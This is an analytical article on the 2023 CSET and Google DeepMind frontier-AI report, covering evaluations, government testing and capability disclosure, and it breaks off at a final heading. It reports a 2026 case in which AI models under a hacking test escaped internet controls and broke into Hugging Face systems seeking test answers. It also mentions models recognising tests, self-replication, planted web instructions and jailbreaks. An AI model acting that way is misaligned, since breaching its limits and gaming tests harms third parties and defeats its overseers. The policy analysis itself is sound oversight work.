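# "Skating to Where the Puck Is Going": the 2023 CSET and Google DeepMind report on frontier AI risks

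## The July 2023 roundtable and what it expected of AI

*Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, by Toner, Ji and colleagues (2023), is a 23-page report on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It summarises a virtual roundtable hosted in July 2023 by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET published the report that October. Toner, Ji and colleagues expected AI systems to become much more capable within a few years. They wanted governments to prepare, chiefly by building technical expertise, encouraging or requiring developers to test their models, and arranging for developers to report dangerous capabilities.

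The title refers to the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who spoke of skating to where the puck was going to be. CSET offers the report as help for policymakers who want to do the same. A law can take years to write, so one designed for the chatbots of 2023 would take effect after AI systems had changed.

### The hosts and their guests

Georgetown's School of Foreign Service has housed CSET since early 2019. The centre analyses emerging technologies for policymakers, focusing on national and international security, and is funded by donations. Shortly before its third year began, it announced a larger grant from its main funder that brought total funding above $100 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, tops the donor list in CSET's *Funding Policy*. The list also includes Google.org, Google's charitable arm, at between $1 million and $10 million, and smaller gifts from Google Research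 and Microsoft. Google's money has gone to both hosts of the roundtable, but the list gives no dates, so it does not show what Google or Microsoft was giving CSET in 2023. CSET's policy states that its analysis must be independent.

The roundtable was one of nine that Google DeepMind counts in 2023, each with a partner organisation and a written report, on subjects ranging from national security to disability and education. The count appears in the company's *The Changing Landscape of AI*, the opening of an unfinished draft summary. A footnote in a later chapter, *What We Learned*, says that one of the nine was a workshop on global governance and another an art-school exhibition. According to Google DeepMind's *Genesis of the Project*, policymakers often came to the company for advice, sometimes on matters it knew less well, such as the effect of AI on jobs or on historically excluded groups,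 and it wanted to learn from people who knew more. The first questions came from a 2022 discussion with the Aspen Institute about sharing the benefits of AI fairly. The company also hoped that the results would help policymakers shape AI regulation. As an AI developer, it has an obvious stake in that regulation, which does not make the exercise insincere but is a reason to look at who took part.

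PNNL's *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023) lists ten people. Four of them wrote the report: Helen Toner, Jessica Ji and John Bansemer of CSET, and Lucy Lim of Google DeepMind. The other six were

- Matt Botvinick and Mikel Rodriguez, also of Google DeepMind;
- Chris Painter of ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and now goes by the name METR;
- Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank;
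- Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft Security Research, who also had two affiliations at the University of California, Berkeley;
- Court Corley, chief scientist for AI at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US national laboratory.

At least one library catalogue credits all ten as authors.

Lim helped write up a discussion of how governments should oversee her employer's products, and three of the ten participants worked for Google DeepMind. Corley was the only participant from a government body, and that body does research. None came from a regulator or a ministry, although the report was meant for policymakers. Toner, the report's first author, was on the board of OpenAI, one of Google DeepMind's main rivals, when she ran the roundtable with Google DeepMind. OpenAI appointed her in September 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), and according to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*, she was still a member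 when the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

CSET states in a disclaimer that the themes "do not necessarily reflect the organizational views" of CSET or Google DeepMind. The "broad consensus" in the report is among ten well-informed people, four of them employed by large technology companies.

### Policy in the summer of 2023

The roundtable took place in the same month that President Biden received seven companies at the White House, on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists their eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about managing risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights (the learned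 numbers that make up a model) from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. To build public trust, they would mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises originally covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple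 lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero in that area.

Those figures reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose its methods would score zero, and firms have some reason to keep their security methods private. But the White House had set up no way to check what companies did, as Wang and colleagues point out, so outsiders have to rely mostly on disclosure.

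*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Whittlestone co-wrote, argued that month for government rules, not just promises. The version from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) calls it important "to begin taking practical steps to regulate frontier AI today". CSET and CNAS also ran a series of workshops together that summer. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* was more cautious, arguing that none of the proposals in circulation was yet "shovel-ready" and that badly designed rules could serve powerful incumbents.

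### Five extensions of the language model

A large language model learns from vast quantities of text how to continue a piece of writing. Most people in 2023 knew such models as chatbots, which answered what a person typed and did nothing else. Participants thought that this picture limited the policy debate. *Pathways & Ideas*, another chapter of Google DeepMind's draft, quotes the report as saying that most discussions of AI's future "are anchored in current technologies" and lack a clear sense of what comes between the present and that future. Botvinick's presentation addressed this gap by describing five ways in which developers were already extending the chatbot.

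**Multimodality** means that a model takes in or produces more than one kind of material, such as text, images, audio or video. A multimodal model can process a photograph of a broken machine and explain in words what is wrong.

**Tool use** lets a model act on things outside itself. The report's examples range from internet plug-ins, which let a model look things up, to control of a user interface. A model that can click and type could act on sites across the web, for example by placing an order, while a chatbot could only describe how to do so.

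**Deeper reasoning and planning** is the ability to split a long task into steps, follow the plan, and notice and correct mistakes along the way. With it, a model that might otherwise write only one good function of a computer program can write the whole program, run it, find out why it fails and try again.

**Memory** matters because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and can't use anything outside it. With a larger window or somewhere to keep notes, the model can start a project on Monday and continue it on Friday.

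The last item is **interaction between AI systems**. One model might hand parts of a job to several others, or negotiate with a model acting for someone else. Google DeepMind's draft describes this item as interaction between the systems and their users. This section instead follows CSET's *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"*, which has "interaction with other systems", because CSET published the report.

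Some participants considered tool use the most worrying of the five in the near term. According to the report, as quoted in *Opportunities & Risks*, they were concerned about "the wide array of potential actions it enables" and the high stakes and unpredictability of what might follow. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only when a person believes it or acts on it, but a model with tools can act without that person. Nobody can list in advance everything that a model with access to the web might do there. PNNL adds that systems which query websites may be more open to attack. A stranger can plant instructions in a web page for the model to follow.

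Tool use also changes what a model can do with its other abilities. Toner and colleagues give the example of mass spear-phishing, in which an attacker sends many people fraudulent messages tailored to each of them. A model's context window may be too short to plan and carry out such a campaign in one go, so someone who examined the model alone would think it harmless. With tools and memory, the same model can call on outside software, save files and return to them later. Examining a model alone can also overstate its danger, since a model that writes instructions for a chemical weapon may add little danger if governments strictly control the ingredients.

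### How the five expectations fared

All five extensions have arrived, though at different speeds. User-interface control became a product in January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI ran a copy of the Chrome browser in the cloud and the model operated it, often stopping to ask the user for confirmation. In the demonstration, OpenAI's staff took back the controls to type in credit card details. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use already did something similar, but users had to run it on their own hardware. A newer design, the agentic browser, builds model control into the browser itself. A program called a harness connects the model to the part of the browser that loads and displays pages, and the user gives orders through a chat window, according to the technology blog Educated Guesswork.

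Such systems need several of the five extensions at once. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) describes them as perceiving a page through a screenshot, a tree of its underlying elements, or both. Reading a screenshot requires a multimodal model. Neither method was satisfactory in mid-2025, since a screenshot does not show what is inside a closed drop-down menu, while the full tree is long, takes a lot of computation to process and is full of irrelevant detail.

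Reasoning advanced faster than reports could keep up with. An international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio finished a survey of AI safety in December 2024 and published it in January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI's o3 showed striking advances in abstract reasoning, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes in its summary, *Final report of the IPCC of AI*. Memory lagged behind. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) listed reasoning and multimodality among the ways in which models were still advancing, and memory, hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and general unreliability among their limits. Those limits have since eased. In late 2026 an AI system can often complete a programming job that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and developers assign whole teams of such systems to a single project.

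People in the field call this kind of system an agent, and in hindsight the five extensions look like a list of an agent's parts. A 2023 UK government paper similarly held that truly autonomous agents would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction. CSET's report on a later workshop about agents, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, still described them as "somewhat rudimentary", though improving quickly.

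The forecast relied more on inside knowledge than on prediction. Botvinick was describing work already under way at his own company and its competitors, and CSET presents the five abilities as ways in which developers were "currently" augmenting their systems. This hardly reduces the forecast's value to officials who lacked that knowledge, and one of the report's main complaints was that expertise was concentrated inside companies. However, a correct list of abilities does not establish that the feared harms would come with them.

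### Acting before proof

In a passage that *Opportunities & Risks* reproduces, Toner and colleagues acknowledged that their concerns about harms were speculative "by necessity", because the capabilities in question had appeared only "in primitive forms". But they held that waiting for definitive proof "would be irresponsible, given the potential severity of the harm that could result".

The argument depends on time as well as severity. In its draft, Google DeepMind urges decision-makers to distinguish the date a dangerous capability emerges from the date it does significant harm. Proof strong enough to convince a determined sceptic tends to arrive close to the second date. Hiring experts, devising tests and setting up reporting channels may take longer than the interval between the two dates. A speaker at a September 2023 panel at Brookings (2023) gave a more general reason for looking ahead: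 intelligence confers power, so both deliberate misuse and accidents can do more damage as AI systems grow more capable.

The opposing principle, that governments should not burden people on the basis of a guess, is a respectable one. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and if the severity of an imagined harm were enough to justify restrictions, no new technology would ever be allowed. Premature rules also impose burdens, which small firms may find harder to bear than the incumbents whose influence was a concern at CSET's workshops. Attention is also limited, and some problems were not speculative. Bias, misinformation and unequal access came up in every conversation of Google DeepMind's series, and biased systems were already known to exist. By 2025 the objection to regulating on a guess had become a political slogan. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reported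 that US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the AI summit in Paris. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told Axios that AI "can and should be regulated".

The sceptic's objection is weaker against most of what the report called for, such as tests, expertise and reports, because these produce the evidence the sceptic says is missing. It has much more force against binding requirements, and CSET's wording, that governments should "encourage—or perhaps require" testing, suggests an awareness of this. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter has since explained one way to narrow the disagreement. A developer states in advance which safeguards a given capability would demand, and halts further development if the capability is about to arrive and the safeguards are not ready. The most burdensome measures then apply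 only if the speculation comes true. Somebody must still detect that it has, and a voluntary commitment leaves the developer to enforce its own halt. Leading developers did pause training on new models in 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, and largely restarted after strengthening their internal safeguards.

A CSET report on AI risk recommends that policymakers express uncertainty with two measures, belief and plausibility, where a single probability would mislead. Belief is roughly the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is the degree to which the evidence fails to rule it out. For many of the dangers discussed in 2023, belief was low and plausibility was high. An estimate of "ten per cent" doesn't show that difference, which should determine whether policymakers gather information or impose restrictions.

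Later evidence supports the report on at least one danger, cyberattacks. In November 2023, the chair's summary of a session at the British AI safety summit said that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries*, 2023). In February 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cited work from 2025 to support the statement that frontier AI enables sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities. A government that had waited for that citation before acting would have lost more than two years. However, a correct guess about cyberattacks does not prove the report's guesses about biological weapons or self-copying models.

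The report's proposals fall into what CSET calls three categories of policy lever. The first is visibility and understanding, under which governments should get developers to test their systems and tell oversight bodies about dangerous capabilities and about threats seen in actual use. The second is defining best practices, so that testing and evaluation follow a standard procedure across companies. The third is incentives and enforcement, with options that include buying only from suppliers that meet set requirements, certifying frontier systems through industry schemes, and reducing the legal liability of companies that disclose problems responsibly.

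## Testing models for danger, and who should do it

All of these levers depend on somebody being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. By 2023 AI companies had begun to check their most advanced models with model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. CSET lists six kinds of dangerous capability that the tests looked for:

1. autonomous replication, in which a model acquires resources, makes copies of itself and adapts to new challenges;
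2. knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as how to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
3. the capacity to carry out offensive cyber operations;
4. the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive people;
5. advanced cognitive abilities, such as planning over a long period and correcting errors;
6. situational awareness, meaning that a model has some understanding of its own development, testing and deployment.

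The abilities on this list are dangerous in different ways. Weapons knowledge, hacking and deception can hurt people directly. Every developer wants a useful model to plan and correct its errors, but those abilities are on the list because they make the others more dangerous. Situational awareness makes the tests less reliable, since a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Developers have not solved that problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

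### How an evaluation works

Developers usually run several evaluations in one subject and then analyse the results, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body. In ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI was using in 2026, a model has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. A program can check the flag, so nobody has to judge how good the attempt was. The testers switch off some of the safeguards that a public version would have, to find out what the model can do even if it would normally refuse. Somebody then has to decide how much a model with a given score could help a criminal, and what protection the model therefore needs.

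Test scores are hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had produced no correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before July 2026. The models may have lacked the skill, the right tools or enough time, and OpenAI allows that some of the tasks may have no known solution. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because a model that fails might still pass with better instructions or software. A government would want an upper bound before it called a model safe.

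### Why a test is only a first step

CSET calls evaluations "a productive first step" that can, at best, give early indications of some risks. Those indications could trigger further safety measures and a duty to report.

One difficulty is that an evaluation usually investigates a single risk, as Google DeepMind warns in *Opportunities & Risks*, so testers may miss a worrying ability outside it. For example, the 2023 list of six capabilities omits automating AI research, while Anthropic's 2026 report has a whole section on the risks of AI that does this. A tester working down the list would have had no reason to look for that ability.

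Toner and colleagues expected many more risks to come from "the way those models interact with their environments" than from capabilities alone. Their examples of the chemical weapon and the phishing campaign show how a test result can overstate or understate a model's danger.

Anyone who wants a chemical weapon needs the instructions, the ingredients, the skill and equipment to combine them, and a way to use the result. Where the state controls the ingredients, an attacker can't make the weapon, however good the instructions are. A test that checks only whether a model can provide the instructions would still rate it as dangerous, and the score would stay the same if the controls lapsed, even though the danger would rise sharply. Unlike most AI companies, chemical regulators and customs officers know how well the controls work. This supports CSET's recommendation that AI experts and specialists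 in particular national security threats work together on the tests.

Testing a model alone can make it look safer than it is, as the spear-phishing example shows. Suppose that a campaign needs 5,000 personal messages and that a model's context window has room for 50. A tester who examined the model alone would see it run out of room after 50 messages. If the model can save files, it needs room only for the current message and a note of its progress, so the size of the window hardly matters. Someone could connect the model to storage and some ordinary software months after the test, without changing the model or working for the developer. Testers therefore have to examine a model together with the tools its users are likely to attach, and test it again when better tools appear.

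*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a later guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question to fit both examples: what can a model enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to do?

### An objection to "dangerous knowledge"

The security writer Alec Muffett thought CSET's list alarmist. In a short, sarcastic blog post, he thanked the AI community for taking in "professional fearmongers" from virtual reality and information security. He took CSET to be assuming that some knowledge is too dangerous to be on the internet, that the problem in cybersecurity is the attack tool rather than the vulnerability, and that people are not already at risk of deceit. He plainly believed none of this. He also anticipated the reply that AI changes the scale of the threat, and answered that his own field had made that argument about spam "and we lost".

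The chemical example partly addresses his complaint, because it accounts for the possibility that a recipe is harmless. But it can't show that a model adds anything to what a determined person could already find online, which is his main point. To find out, a tester would have to compare people working with the model against similar people working without it.

The phishing example is a better answer on scale. Spam takes little effort because a sender can give everybody the same message. A convincing personal message used to take a person time to produce, and a model with tools removes most of that work. But this is a thought experiment, not evidence, and Muffett could fairly reply that people already use the same defences against spam. He is also right that repairing a flaw stops every attacker, human or machine, from using it. His distinction between tool and vulnerability gets weaker, though,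 once the tool can find new vulnerabilities faster than people repair them.

### Who should do the testing

Several participants in the roundtable thought that industry carried too much of the responsibility for managing risk. CSET proposes instead that companies keep improving the science of evaluation and report their results, while governments acquire enough expertise to specify and run evaluations. Independent organisations would also carry out tests and audits, which would add capacity, but CSET thinks governments would still need their own. This is sensible, because officials who couldn't run a test themselves would have trouble telling a thorough audit from a poor one.

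Procurement and certification would give developers a reason to run the tests. A government can refuse to buy from developers who skip them. This doesn't require regulating the whole industry, but it only influences companies that want the government's business. Certification could also work through private customers, if they come to insist on it, but an industry that runs its own certification may set a standard it already meets. Both methods apply to products for sale, so they give a company little reason to test a model it never means to sell.

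### Government testers

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, a month after CSET published the report. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024 the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, in subjects that included biology and hacking, and cautioned that their findings were preliminary because they had limited time. The roundtable wanted public employees who can design and run tests, and the institutes come close to that. But they depended on agreements with the companies, and a developer that declined to share its model would have broken no law.

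In 2026 the American arrangement became less voluntary. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies were also to design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Developers would give the government access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

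A week before the Commerce Department acted, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, praised the order for laying the basis of a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory. The government soon turned to compulsion, but without publishing rules. According to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to release it. The Center considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October Conner still could not establish which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects the British institute, because most of the leading models are American.

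The framework meets part of the 2023 proposals by giving the federal government its own test and a way to make companies take it. But it covers only hacking, one of the six capabilities. Because the benchmark is classified, it also does little to establish a standard practice across the industry or inform the public, both of which CSET wanted.

### An outside auditor at Anthropic

The outside auditors that CSET had in mind now exist, including METR, formerly ARC Evals. Chris Painter, later METR's policy director, attended the roundtable. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

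The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

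Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact or veto their text. Anthropic redacted nothing, but its veto still matters because readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have appeared.

Anthropic had already announced better terms for later work. Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that, from 15 October, six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early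 warning threshold. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

That may well be a legitimate reason, but the public still sees only part of the case for METR's conclusions. Government experts who could see the rest would help, which supports CSET's view that auditors cannot replace the state. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic doubt about whether auditors can yet "verify" much, since companies do not make standardised claims about safety and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

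### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a test for dangerous capabilities caused the kind of harm such tests are meant to prevent. OpenAI was running the test, ExploitGym, on several models with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls separating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

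According to OpenAI, its models first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May. One of its teams noticed instances of this in late May, but the staff who handled a security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those instances were, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations. By 11 July the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own models the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

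OpenAI has since acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. For that reason, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling agents "rogue". They fear that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect managers' decisions will end up making the company's defence for it. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

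A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Helen Toner, by then CSET's executive director, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) that testing before release does not account for how heavily companies use their newest models internally. She compares AI developers to chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where governments oversee what happens inside as well as what comes out. She would start by running the existing pre-release tests on the best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Later steps might include placing examiners inside AI companies, as governments do with large banks.

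Later information from OpenAI strengthens her case. She described the more advanced of the two models as not yet cleared for release, but OpenAI wrote in August that the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never intended to release, so a test tied to a release date would not have covered it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely in outside use than in use inside the company.

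Quarterly tests might not have caught the problem, however, because about six and a half weeks separated the first unauthorised internet access from the break-in at Hugging Face. Four companies, including OpenAI, had let an outsider examine the risks of the AI agents they used internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but that exercise ended ten weeks before the trouble began. More tests would also mean that companies more often run capable models with lowered safeguards. A resident examiner who heard about the late-May observations and had the authority to stop the evaluations would have had a better chance of catching the problem.

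The 2023 roundtable had expected models with such abilities, and its list includes offensive hacking, long-term planning and situational awareness. But neither CSET's executive summary nor its one-page summary identifies use inside a company as a separate risk. Their advice to test models is not limited to the period before release, so officials could have applied it to internal models, though neither summary suggests this. CSET took up the subject later, in a July 2025 workshop on using AI to automate AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls such automation a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that warrants preparation now.

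## Reporting dangerous capabilities to government and other developers

In the Hugging Face incident, one OpenAI team did not know the significance of what another had noticed. Such gaps in knowledge are wider between organisations. A developer may learn that its model can break into industrial control systems long before the agency that protects power stations finds out, and a rival about to train a similar model may never hear of it.

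CSET wanted developers to tell "oversight bodies" about their evaluation results, the dangerous capabilities they found and "real-world threat intelligence", meaning knowledge of what people are actually doing with a model. For instance, a company that runs a chatbot can see that a group of accounts is using it to write fraudulent messages, and often nobody else can. In its two-page summary, CSET also asked developers to tell other AI developers, and called for clear protocols that a company can follow when it discovers a worrying capability or threat. There is a reason to tell even competitors, because companies train their models in similar ways and a capability that appears in one model is likely to appear in others.

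### Why reduce liability

CSET also suggested reducing legal liability "for companies that disclose responsibly". Suppose a company tests a model, finds it gives real help with a nerve agent, adds safeguards and releases it. If somebody gets past the safeguards and people die, the test report becomes evidence that the company knew of the danger, so its lawyers might have preferred that nobody ran the test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

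Some of the legal risks are specific to this work. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) says that a tester whose model derives classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties under American secrecy laws. Proving that a model's design for a controlled substance works might require making the substance, which is a crime.

It is hard to decide how far the protection should go. Broad protection would help a company that reported a danger and then released the model anyway, and the threat of lawsuits is one of the few deterrents to carelessness. A narrower rule could stop claimants from using the report itself against the company while leaving it liable for what it did. CSET's summaries do not specify which rule is meant or define "responsibly". Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour for liability "arising from participation in the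 reporting framework", which is closer to the narrow rule, and cite environmental and financial regulation as models.

### Plans for accidents

CSET asked both policymakers and developers to consider crisis management plans for AI accidents. It didn't specify what a plan should include, but the obvious things are who may shut a model down, which agency the company calls, and who warns other companies. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers should get to know their emergency contacts in advance.

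Governments have been slow to prepare. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) calls preparedness for severe risks "inadequate" and urges institutions to get better at detecting and investigating incidents. It is based on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries. The break-in at Hugging Face happened five months after the report was published.

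### The vulnerabilities analogy

PNNL's article on the roundtable suggests adapting the US government's vulnerabilities equities process to AI. That process governs what the government does with software flaws that it knows about and the public does not. PNNL wrongly describes it as a voluntary scheme in which companies have an incentive to disclose flaws "with no liability to themselves". An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in a popular phone, for example, can protect the phone's owners by telling the manufacturer, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government's 2017 charter for the process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, sets out how agencies should weigh these options and favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

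PNNL may have had an older version in mind, the U.S. government's once-secret *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), which also covered flaws that private companies had disclosed to the government. But that version still dealt with what officials did with the information afterwards.

The analogy is useful at a later stage than the one PNNL had in mind. Once a developer has told the government that a model can break into power grids, officials have the same choice between warning people and exploiting the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government should credibly signal that it does not intend to turn a reported capability into a weapon. Aspen Digital applies similar reasoning to early access to models with strong hacking skills. It argues that developers should not decide alone who gets this access, and that shared rules should balance the interests of everyone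 affected.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a closer model for the reporting itself. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, sometimes through an intermediary, and publishes the details once a fix is available. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers use a similar process to tell one another about significant risks and ways of reducing them.

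However, as PNNL acknowledges, nobody knows how to patch an AI system the way a programmer patches software. A programmer can correct the faulty lines of code and send out an update, but a model's hacking skill isn't located in particular lines. The model acquires it in training, along with the programming skill that customers pay for. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers or restrict who uses it, but users find ways around refusals, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

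Secrecy about an ordinary flaw is needed only until the manufacturer issues a repair and people install it, whereas secrecy about a capability stops helping once another developer trains an equally able model, whether or not anybody is ready. Reporting can therefore do little more than allow time for repairs elsewhere, such as to a power station's software or to the checks that DNA-synthesis companies make on their orders.

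Disclosure often works badly even when a developer can address the flaw. Barton-Cooper's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes the problems facing independent researchers who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Each company has its own reporting channel, confidentiality agreements can keep researchers quiet, and the company judges how severe its own flaws are.

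### Who would receive what

Kolt and nine colleagues worked out a reporting system in more detail than CSET had. The group included Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind, who had taken part in the roundtable, and a CSET researcher.

Under the scheme, only governments would learn how a company builds its models, including the architecture, training data, computing power and any planned training runs. For cybersecurity, governments would also get the locations of data centres and a list of known weaknesses in the software the company relies on. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of danger, including test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. They would also receive descriptions of the company's safeguards, including occasions when those safeguards failed.

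Near misses are worth reporting because existing records leave them out. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, all of them on harm that had already happened.

A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This condition gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding. However, the developer that refuses to take part may be the one that most needs a warning, and its ignorance could endanger people who had no say in its decision. Kolt and colleagues do not discuss this drawback.

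To protect trade secrets, Kolt and colleagues propose that competitors receive only the part of a report they need. If somebody misuses a model, competitors would learn about the misuse but not how the company trained the model. Kolt and colleagues admit that safety information is hard to separate from trade secrets, since a technique for making a model behave well can also make it a better product.

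To protect companies' reputations, other developers and outside experts would receive some reports without the reporting company's name, but governments would know which company sent them. Readers could often guess because so few companies work at the frontier, and Kolt and colleagues concede that the tests a company describes may identify it. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages for reporting in good faith, so that no company has to worry about being the only one to report. The liability protection and the penalties for false reports would both need legislation.

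Reporting depends on the government being able to keep the information secret and understand it. A single office holding every developer's data-centre locations and software weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues therefore list information security first among the qualities a recipient needs, and allow a developer to tell some agencies about a dangerous capability and not others.

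### From finder to defender

O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts, concentrate on what happens after someone discovers a dangerous capability. This *finder* may be a developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a *coordinator*, preferably inside the US government, which sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to *defenders*, meaning agencies, companies or others who can reduce the danger.

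"Skating to Where the Puck Is Going" describes a hypothetical case in which a leading company is partway through training a model when its evaluators discover a sharp increase in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. They tell the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency repeats the evaluation, is alarmed, and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and limits its planned release.

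Federal agencies and the company then use the model to search for weaknesses in several kinds of infrastructure so that the infrastructure's owners can fix the problems. A year later, a hostile state develops a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the plan works only if attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it until the defences are ready. The year allowed for preparing those defences now looks optimistic. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that models with "remarkable cyber capabilities" have emerged and that, according to most assessments, China either has them already or will develop them in slightly less than a year. Owners of old industrial equipment would have to repair it before then.

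It is also unclear what someone who finds a dangerous capability should report. Many of the experts thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator if they fear punishment for staying silent, or report nothing if they are unsure of their legal protection.

### What became law

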